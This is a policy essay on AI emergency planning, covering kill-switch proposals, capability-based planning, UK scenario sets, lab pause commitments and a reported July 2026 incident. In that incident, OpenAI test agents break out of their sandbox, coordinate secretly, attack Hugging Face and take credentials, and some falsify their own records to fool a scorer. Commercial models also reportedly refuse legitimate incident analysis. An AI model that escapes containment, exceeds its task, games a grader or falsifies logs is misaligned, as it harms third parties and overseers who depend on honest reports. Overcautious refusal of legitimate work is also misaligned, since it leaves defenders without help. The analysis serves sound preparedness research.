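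Britain is in a similar position. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel. It would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk, and would require operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. Eleven MPs supported it, but the government had not endorsed it. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. Ministers can already make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, so the equipment and exercises may be more valuable than the new powers, because nobody can improvise them in a crisis.

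| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| China's emergency plan and AI guidelines | Issued 2025 | Government and AI companies |
| EU Code of Practice | Issued 2025, voluntary | Developers |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect January 2027 | Developers |
| British shutdown powers | Proposed amendments | Ministers and data centres |
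| Australian kill-switch bill | Introduced September 2026, not law | Developers and government |

The Australian bill, introduced by an independent member of parliament, would also halt construction of new AI data centres, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check*.

These proposals offer only modest support for the claim that planning exposes missing legal powers. The British amendment was backed by Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, and may have come more from that campaign than from response planning. In some places the existing powers may be too broad. Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that many American states define a disaster loosely enough to include any "man-made" threat to life or property. Once a governor declares a disaster, they can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and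 take over private property. After governors used their emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

The Cato Institute wants legislators to define an AI emergency in advance, based on findings that outsiders can verify, and to limit the scope and duration of emergency powers. This is sensible, and easier to do before a particular governor or company is involved. But requiring verifiable findings conflicts with acting early on weak evidence, which less disruptive shutdowns are supposed to make possible. One compromise is to let officials act quickly for a few days but require independent proof before they continue. The British amendment is more cautious about shutdowns and would give operators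 as much notice as possible and let them challenge a shutdown in the High Court. In a fast-moving incident there might be no time for either, so the law would have to make clear whether the machines stay off while the judges decide.

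## Capability-based planning: preparing for many scenarios at once

Capability-based planning is a method for finding preparations that are useful in many different emergencies. Planners describe a range of emergencies, ask what a government would have to be able to do in each, and look for the abilities that recur. For example, a reliable way to get ministers, companies and allied governments talking within an hour would help both if an AI agent escaped onto rented servers and if someone used AI to engineer an epidemic. A law that lets a minister close a data centre would help in the first emergency but would do nothing for hospitals in the second.

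Mengesha and colleagues, five researchers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, applied capability-based planning to AI in August 2026. They argue that governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top, and that this works badly for AI because experts disagree widely about what is coming.

### Fifteen American disasters

The method comes from defence. In 2001 the US Defense Department announced that it would plan more around how an enemy might fight than around who the enemy might be. War Plan Orange, by contrast, had started with a named opponent.

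American homeland security officials adopted the method after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They wrote 15 planning scenarios, listed about 1,600 tasks that such disasters might require, and worked out which capabilities people would need to perform them. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) names 37 capabilities, including search and rescue, laboratory testing and emergency communications. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, later credited the list with giving the country a common terminology.

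*The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005), a report written for Congress, lists 12 of the 15 scenarios as terrorist attacks, four of them with chemicals. The other three were an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. Officials defended this emphasis by arguing that weapons of mass destruction were the gravest threat and the one the country was least ready for. That was a reasonable argument, but the emphasis also affected how people trained, because some federal grants in 2005 paid only for exercises about terrorism. The hurricane scenario assumed 1,000 deaths and damage in the millions of dollars. Hurricane Katrina, which struck in August 2005, killed more people than that and did over $100 billion of damage.

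Mengesha and colleagues say the choice of scenarios skewed the list of capabilities towards terrorism. It probably did, but the list is less skewed than the scenarios themselves, 12 out of 15 of which involved terrorism. By a rough count, seven of the 37 capabilities deal mainly with attacks, and most of the others would be useful after any disaster. Translating scenarios into capabilities seems to have reduced the bias, but it cannot identify a need that was absent from every scenario.

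Listing capabilities also does not ensure that anyone has them. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that officials had not completed 49 of the 72 plans for carrying out national preparedness policies. FEMA was still developing measures for assessing capabilities, and nobody systematically tracked whether agencies had fixed the faults that exercises revealed. Britain had the same trouble with follow-up after Exercise Cygnus.

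### Eight scenarios for each threat

Mengesha and colleagues try to make their choice of scenarios less arbitrary. They cover four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biology and in cyberattacks. For each class, they set three yes-or-no questions before collecting any scenarios. For loss of control, they ask whether the AI is held by a few actors or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each combination, preferring the more severe when several fit. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, though the published analyses use 28 or 29.

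This shows the bias but doesn't remove it. Gruetzemacher's framework separates accidents from systems that deliberately resist people, but none of the three questions about loss of control does. A library could therefore fill all eight places with hostile systems and include no accidents.

In this method, a capability is a function applied to a target. For example, "contain × compute" means a government can cut off the computing hardware an AI system runs on. The team lists 65 of these pairs and rates each one against each scenario on five criteria.

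| Criterion | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Whether the scenario creates a need for it | Yes or no |
| Deployable (D) | Whether a competent government could improvise it in time | Yes or no |
| Necessary (N) | Whether the response fails without it because nothing can replace it | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness (E) | How far it changes the outcome | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
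| Side effects (X) | How much harm its use does | 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (severe) |

Side effects count as severe if they last for years after the measure ends, or fall on people who faced little of the risk. Raters write down their reasons before scoring. The scales are coarse because the team thinks a few raters can produce a reliable ordering but not precise numbers.

### Working the count by hand

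The ratings do not rank anything until someone chooses a decision rule. The simplest one in the paper is the no-regret count:

*|{s: A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|*

The formula gives the number of scenarios, *s*, in which the capability is applicable, has at least some real effect and does no severe harm. The table below applies it to three invented capabilities and four invented scenarios. Each cell lists effectiveness, then side effects, and "N" marks a capability that nothing can replace.

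| | Runaway agent | AI cyberattack | Engineered epidemic | Attempted takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis team | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Server shutdown | 3, 2, N | 3, 2 | Not applicable | 3, 3, N |
| Backup supplies | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

The server shutdown scores 2 because it passes in the runaway agent and cyberattack scenarios. It fails in the epidemic because nobody needs it, and in the takeover because it does severe harm, even though it works. The backup supplies score 3, failing only in the runaway agent scenario, where the agent has not disrupted anything yet. The crisis team scores 4 because it passes in all four scenarios.

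Other rules give different rankings from the same ratings. Suppose only the attempted takeover threatens human existence, the highest of the paper's three severity levels (S = 3).

| Decision rule | Test | Crisis team | Server shutdown | Backup supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Do no harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Decisive only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
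| No substitute | N, E ≥ 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Worst case | N, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The crisis team ranks first under the rules that reward measures for being often useful and harmless. The shutdown moves from last to first when the rule rewards a decisive effect or the lack of a substitute. A government concerned mostly with surviving the worst case would therefore buy different capabilities from one that wants steady value, even if both agreed on every rating.

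"No-regret" overstates what the first rule guarantees, because the rule allows significant side effects as long as they are not severe. It also treats a capability that is useless in a scenario the same as one that would do lasting damage there, since both fail the test. The shutdown, for example, would still score 2 if it were merely useless in the takeover scenario. A planner who wants to avoid regret should look at how a capability fails as well as its score.

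These rules are appealing under deep uncertainty because they don't require probabilities. The best-known older rule of this type, minimax, chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Mengesha and colleagues use "minimax" more loosely, to mean keeping anything that has no substitute.

### Thirteen capabilities out of 65

The team has rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities. The researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and they say they hold the rankings lightly. The results are best read as a demonstration of the method.

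Mobilising institutions and joint international action ranked at or near the top under every rule except the one that counts only decisive effects. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in one of the 28 scenarios (4%), while containing AI systems already in use passed in nine (32%), the highest share. If the high rankings for mobilising institutions and joint action held up with more raters, a government could start on coordination before deciding how much risk it will accept.

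Coordination ranks high partly because of the pilot's method. Almost every crisis calls for some coordination, and meetings have few side effects. The pilot also splits containment into separate capabilities for computing hardware, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. A single merged capability would pass wherever any of the four passes, so containment would probably rise in the table. Because the ranking depends on how finely the capabilities are divided, it is a weak guide to spending.

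The deployability ratings are more informative. The team judged that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance to have them in time in most scenarios. The gap between what was needed in the scenarios and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can take on some of the work. Players in Robot Insurgency likewise asked for tools that nobody had built.

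### Why eleven out of twelve may be worth nothing

In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, meaning they applied, had some effect and had no substitute. If all 12 are truly indispensable, a government with 11 of them fails just as one with none does, so partial preparation does not give proportional protection.

Having all 12 on paper would not be enough either. If each has a 90% chance of working when needed, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28%. If each has a 95% chance, that rises to about 54%. The number could also be higher than 12, because the team has not rated the other 52 capabilities.

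There are good reasons to doubt the figure, though. When rating a capability, the team assumes that the earlier measures it would normally build on are missing and that the later ones it leads to are in place. That keeps the ratings consistent, but it means the team rates each capability under a different set of assumptions. The team also can't count an earlier measure as a substitute, because it has assumed that measure is missing. Twelve such ratings therefore do not show that a real response needs all 12 capabilities at once.

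Real responses can also partly succeed. A government that can find an escaped agent and cut off half its servers has not regained control, but it may have gained a week. The rating doesn't capture partial success because it records only whether a response fails without the capability.

Even so, the result is a reason not to buy a little of everything. In some scenarios only a few capabilities are indispensable, and coordination recurs in the smallest of these sets. A government with limited money could complete the small sets first, so that it can handle at least some emergencies from start to finish. As cheap first steps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied governments already exist. They add that no body in Britain is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would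 require.

### The British government's five worlds

Two months earlier, the British Government Office for Science had published a different kind of scenario set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five whole worlds and is meant for every department, from health to defence. It starts from six uncertainties and scores each world from 1 to 5 on each of them: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how far it displaces workers, and whether countries cooperate.

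The office first built such a set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. That set started from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team discarded combinations that made no sense, cut the rest to 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. For 2026, the office rewrote the worlds and made worker displacement a separate uncertainty.

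| World in 2030 | Capability | Security | Control of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | Systems sometimes surprise their operators, with limited damage |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | Rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended, but people override them less and less |
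| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | The leading system hides its goals and controls critical systems |

Open Frontier is the most interesting scenario for anyone planning against loss of control. AI progress slows after 2028, but rogue systems still coordinate large numbers of copies and grow over time, because powerful models are openly available and attackers outpace defenders. Response plans may therefore be necessary even if AI progress stalls.

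The office gives no likelihoods for the scenarios and assumes the British government takes no action in them, so that officials can add a policy and see how it fares. For example, the proposed power to shut down British data centres would rarely matter in Slow Burn. In Open Frontier, people could run the same models elsewhere. In Transformation Economy, Britain increasingly relies on cloud computing in the rest of Europe, where a British minister could not order a shutdown. In Take-Off, the shutdown might disable services that the AI already runs. This comparison takes only a few minutes and shows that the power depends heavily on agreements with other countries, which people debating the wording of the law might miss.

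The office also suggests working backwards from a preferred future and testing plans against sudden shocks. But its worlds do not specify who must be able to do what in an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues add this step. They checked their library of scenarios against the five worlds and found that every scenario could happen in at least two, though sometimes only in a weakened form. They conclude that preparing for these scenarios is no-regret given the government's own uncertainty about which world will arise. That goes too far, since a scenario that fits two worlds may not arise in the other three. Most of their scenarios fit the Take-Off world better than Slow Burn.

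A broad set of scenarios also helps only if officials keep it broad. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the strategic question was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. That may well be right, but it makes the planning depend on a forecast again, and it leaves out the slow-moving scenario that includes rogue systems.

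### What breadth costs

The number of possible futures grows much faster than anyone's ability to study them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that advocates scenario planning for AI, describes one study whose five factors produced 486 combinations, and another whose 14 factors produced more than 15 million. Planners have to discard nearly all of them based on plausibility, which is a rough judgement of likelihood.

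The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used this method to reduce the 512 combinations of nine yes-or-no factors to about ten stories. It set aside worlds where alignment fails but AI has not automated AI research, reasoning that AI systems there would be less capable and therefore less dangerous. The British office kept a similar combination in Open Frontier. The two define their terms differently, so their choices don't flatly contradict each other, but they show that one careful team can filter out a future that another thinks worth planning for.

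Even after the filtering, the ratings lack depth. Rating 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios means 1,820 pairs, with up to five ratings each, before a second person checks any of them. *AI 2027* describes one story in more detail than anyone could give to each pair. A rater may record that coordination is effective without noticing that the telephones are down, a problem that players did notice in one run of Robot Insurgency. The team has tried using language models as raters, which would save time, but says that someone must first validate them against experts.

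The ratings also leave out cost. Paul Davis, who set out capability-based planning for defence at RAND in 2002, included choosing within a budget in its definition. Mengesha and colleagues count financial cost as a side effect only at the lowest level of the scale, so a telephone list and a national reserve of generators could get the same score. They present the result as a ranking, not as a way to allocate resources.

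The objection about likelihood is harder to answer. Leaving out probabilities does not make the count neutral, because it gives every scenario equal weight, so the choice of scenarios determines how much each type of threat counts. This is how the 12 terrorist attacks came to count for more than the hurricane. Mengesha and colleagues accept the point, but they argue that weighting scenarios by likelihood would bring back the predictions they are trying to avoid.

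Planners often don't need a full forecast. In the invented table, the crisis team passes in every scenario, so it ranks at least as high as the other options under the no-regret rule, whatever the probabilities. The order of the shutdown and the backup supplies does depend on likelihood. Both pass in the cyberattack, so that scenario doesn't affect their order. Only the shutdown passes against the runaway agent, and only the supplies pass in the epidemic and the takeover. The shutdown therefore ranks higher if the runaway agent is more likely than the epidemic and the takeover combined. For example, if the runaway agent has a 50% chance, the cyberattack 40%, and the epidemic and takeover 10% combined, the shutdown passes 90% of the time and the supplies 50%, which reverses their unweighted order.

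Experts who cannot agree on four probabilities may still agree on that one comparison. Convergence Analysis makes a similar case for using scenarios and forecasts together. It argues that few strategies work in every future, so planners eventually have to ask which futures are likelier, and they can use the scenarios to decide which forecasts are worth making. The same table could help planners choose which scenarios to develop in detail. If the choice between a shutdown and a stockpile depends on the runaway agent scenario, they can write that one out in full, rehearse it with the people who run the servers, and leave the others in outline.

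## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: plans meet a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face cut them off. This was not an AI takeover, since the agents were trying to pass a test, gained no lasting power, and were shut down once staff understood what was happening. But OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. It also tested advice about detection, escalation and authority that planners had previously only been able to rehearse.

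### From a note in May to a shutdown in July

The first signs came two months before the breach. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an agent in training on 12 May could not get a file it needed, so it left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Others found the note and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. Some agents also reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block access to it. An OpenAI team observed both behaviours around 26 May.

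On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the internal service, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, closed the gaps they had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

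| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 | An alarm at OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the test |
| 20 | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face its agents were probably involved |
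| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down its remaining work with the main model's family |

Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents reached an internal database and some of the company's source code. They could have changed software that Hugging Face distributes, but the company found no sign that any altered software had been distributed.

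Cutting off the agents at Hugging Face did not stop them at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in further test runs gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the decisive alarm.

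The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. By then it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise gave different advice depending on whom they blamed for an attack. Here, identifying the source took a week, even though both companies were willing to cooperate and the agents' developer was an American firm with detailed logs.

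OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it wanted to switch off. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the model family was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that was still in use. Copies outside the company's own machines would be much harder to find.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, although each was meant to work alone. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

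Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them and divided up the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but took part anyway. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their environment when the proper tools didn't work.

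Early accounts described the attack as a search for the test's answers. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The distinction made no difference to Hugging Face, but it shows how long it can take to work out why an AI system acted as it did. The investigators had weeks to study over a thousand transcripts, while an official choosing between a quick restart and a long shutdown might have an hour.

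METR also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check those records. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale. Response plans should therefore not depend on logs that the system under investigation can alter.

The breach was not a bid for power. In Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, a Hugging Face employee says the agent wasn't trying to break things and ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. Like the coding system's deletion of a live database, the breach arguably meets the EU's definition of loss of control but not the stricter one in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, because people had a clear way to regain control. The report's 2026 edition found that current systems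 could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

The incident is good evidence of how people behave when they start to lose control of a system, but poor evidence of whether the same measures would contain a system trying to avoid being stopped. These agents aimed to deceive a scoring program, while a system seeking power would also have reason to deceive the security staff.

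We also can't tell from one breach how often agents will do this. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later experiment, the company found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. That is reassuring for customers, but the breach happened in an internal test without those protections.

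### An alarm without a rule for stopping

A year before the breach, Somani and colleagues urged developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures. Their advice fits the breach closely, because the weakest point was what happened after people noticed something wrong.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This may be true, but the alarm on 27 June came two weeks earlier, and the people who investigated it let the test continue. A better alarm would have helped only if someone had also been expected to act on it.

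Responsibility was scattered. One team saw the message board in May and other staff saw it in June, but in early July the incident response leaders still did not know how significant it was. OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but the company said the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. Britain had a similar problem before Covid-19, when officials held one exercise on influenza and another on a coronavirus and never considered the two together.

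Under a rule OpenAI wrote after the breach, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the default was to continue unless staff had a reason to stop. Under the new rule, the teams would probably have paused the June run, because the alarm was genuine.

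Pausing a test also costs far less than shutting down a country's networks. Suppose a pause costs $100,000, a breach would cost $50 million, and the pause has an 80% chance of preventing it. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a breach exceeds $100,000 ÷ ($50 million × 0.8), or 0.25%. Staff could therefore respond to many false alarms and still save money on average, provided that the false alarms didn't lead them to ignore later ones.

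OpenAI notified Hugging Face the same day it understood what had happened, and it told the public the next day. A legal deadline for reporting would therefore have made little difference if it ran only from when the company knew its agents were involved. In September, OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

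Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to an open model that they could run on their own machines, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face now advises others to test such a model and have it ready before an incident. Doing so is close to a no-regret measure, since it would be just as useful against a human hacker.

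The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, also had an incident in late July. According to Dubach, OpenAI described it as separate from the Hugging Face breach. The institute reportedly ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. At OpenAI, about five and a half hours passed on 19 July between the alarm and the first steps to stop the test. The institute seems to have responded faster, but the comparison is rough. The hour was presumably counted from when staff noticed, the institute may have had far fewer machines to isolate, and by late July everyone in the field had a recent reason to take an alarm seriously.

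Most of what is known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company, but OpenAI's response was outside their remit, and OpenAI could redact information that was not public. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An outside investigator could ask why the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run in June, which OpenAI's report does not explain.

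### Promises and pauses

An if-then commitment is a promise to act once an AI system crosses a threshold. Its purpose is to settle a hard decision before the company is under pressure. For this to work, people must be able to tell when the system has crossed the threshold, the promised measure must be specific, and the company must have some reason to keep its word when doing so is expensive.

Anthropic dropped its best-known commitment, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind, even though everyone benefits if all the companies slow down. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*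 (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. But the change means Anthropic would not pause in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks. Outsiders also cannot easily check how large a company's lead is.

OpenAI's commitment on cyberattacks did have an effect. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its risk thresholds, OpenAI was to stop further development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached that level, and had paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with its most powerful cyber capabilities restricted.

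OpenAI deserves credit for acting before it was sure. But the company also wrote the threshold, decided whether Astra had crossed it, and judged its own safeguards good enough. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. The commitment made OpenAI take precautions but gave no one else a say in whether they were sufficient.

The training pauses were less planned. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety because of the escape. OpenAI's technical report, published eight days later, says its triggers for escalating such incidents are still under development, so the company presumably decided on the August pause ad hoc.

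On 20 September another model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI says a second model monitoring it detected this, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI stopped the affected run, as its August rule would have required, and went further by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 24 October, although The Insider dates it to 1 October. The models now train without live internet access.

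The September incident suggests that OpenAI had become better at noticing and stopping an escape, but that it still could not reliably prevent one.

| Measure in 2026 | Promised in advance? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI shuts down the model family behind the July breach | No |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training in August | No |
| OpenAI restricts Astra because of its cyber capabilities | Yes, in its own framework |
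| OpenAI stops the training run that reached the internet in September | Yes, under its August rule |
| OpenAI halts its other most capable models for 11 days | No |
| OpenAI admits outside evaluators in November | Yes, but with less access than promised |
| Anthropic delays training its next model from November to January | No |

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's plan to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Apollo, for instance, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply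 because a finding is unfavourable. These terms offer less than Altman promised but are a real improvement on six days of access after an accident.

Most of the pauses in 2026 were improvised, and a company that had withdrawn its pledge to pause later delayed a model anyway. This is weak evidence that written commitments are unnecessary, because the pauses were short, ranging from 11 days to a planned six weeks, and two of the three came after an embarrassing incident had already made the need to stop clear. None of them tested whether a company would give up its lead for a year because of a danger it could not yet show to the public. Commitments are supposed to help most with that decision, and there is little evidence about it so far.

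### A switch that works in 35 seconds

OpenAI's most concrete preparation since the breach is a system called Control Room. Before a model in OpenAI's research systems produces any output, the software running it must request permission from Control Room. If someone has stopped the task, the request fails, and all output ends within 35 seconds. Anyone running a model as an agent must first get approval for a written argument that the work is safe. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, and such checks might have caught the version staff missed until 29 July.

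This closely resembles the circuit-breaker that Gruetzemacher recommended for data centres. The models also stop if Control Room breaks down or someone attacks it. This protection already covered research on frontier models when The Insider described it, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the task, and on 27 June nobody made that decision. Control Room lets the monitoring model give the order, which removes some of the delay but relies heavily on the monitor's judgement. The switch also works only on computers that OpenAI controls, so it could not stop an agent that had copied itself to rented servers.

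In a policy statement of 18 November, OpenAI said it had learned from the July breach that it could not rely on isolation alone. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ITHome, reports that the company now relies more on alignment and live monitoring once its own staff start using a model, because staff may give the model access to the internet, internal messages and code. A model can be more dangerous before release than after, since it may have wider access and fewer restrictions.

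### Rehearsing the day after

AI companies are also planning for something much worse than the July breach. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophe, which they thought would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams rehearse a range of scenarios, but said these are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

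Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* compares this planning to the Pentagon's war games. The comparison is generous if Curi's account is complete, because the scenarios she describes are mostly about politics. The planners assume that Democrats will gain power in the midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly, and they focus mainly on educating members of Congress. In war games at Newport, American officers practised fighting the Japanese fleet. In a comparable exercise, an AI company's night staff would trace a rogue agent while someone phoned the bank it had attacked.

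Curi quotes no one who objects to the companies' hope of shaping the laws that follow a disaster, but others have raised related concerns. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that some critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite rules that favour established companies. The article rejects the charge because dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in private. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

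Executives who are sincerely frightened can still lobby for rules that suit them, so it is more useful to look at what their companies propose. A draft law that required the companies that wrote it to accept outside investigators, or to stop work when an official told them to, would be hard to dismiss as self-serving. Publishing the drafts before a crisis would give other people time to find the gaps and argue about them.

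Some of the proposals are now public. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to the need for stronger safeguards and said no safety incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving models' capabilities to safety and related tasks, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue.

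Amodei also proposed principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before each training run, before internal use and before release, and report serious incidents publicly. The internal-use requirement is the most relevant to the July breach, because the model that did most of the damage was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Amodei also wants mandatory testing by government or licensed auditors, and a regulator that can block a dangerous model.

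Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. In early December, both sets of ideas were still proposals. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. For now, Anthropic alone will judge that progress.
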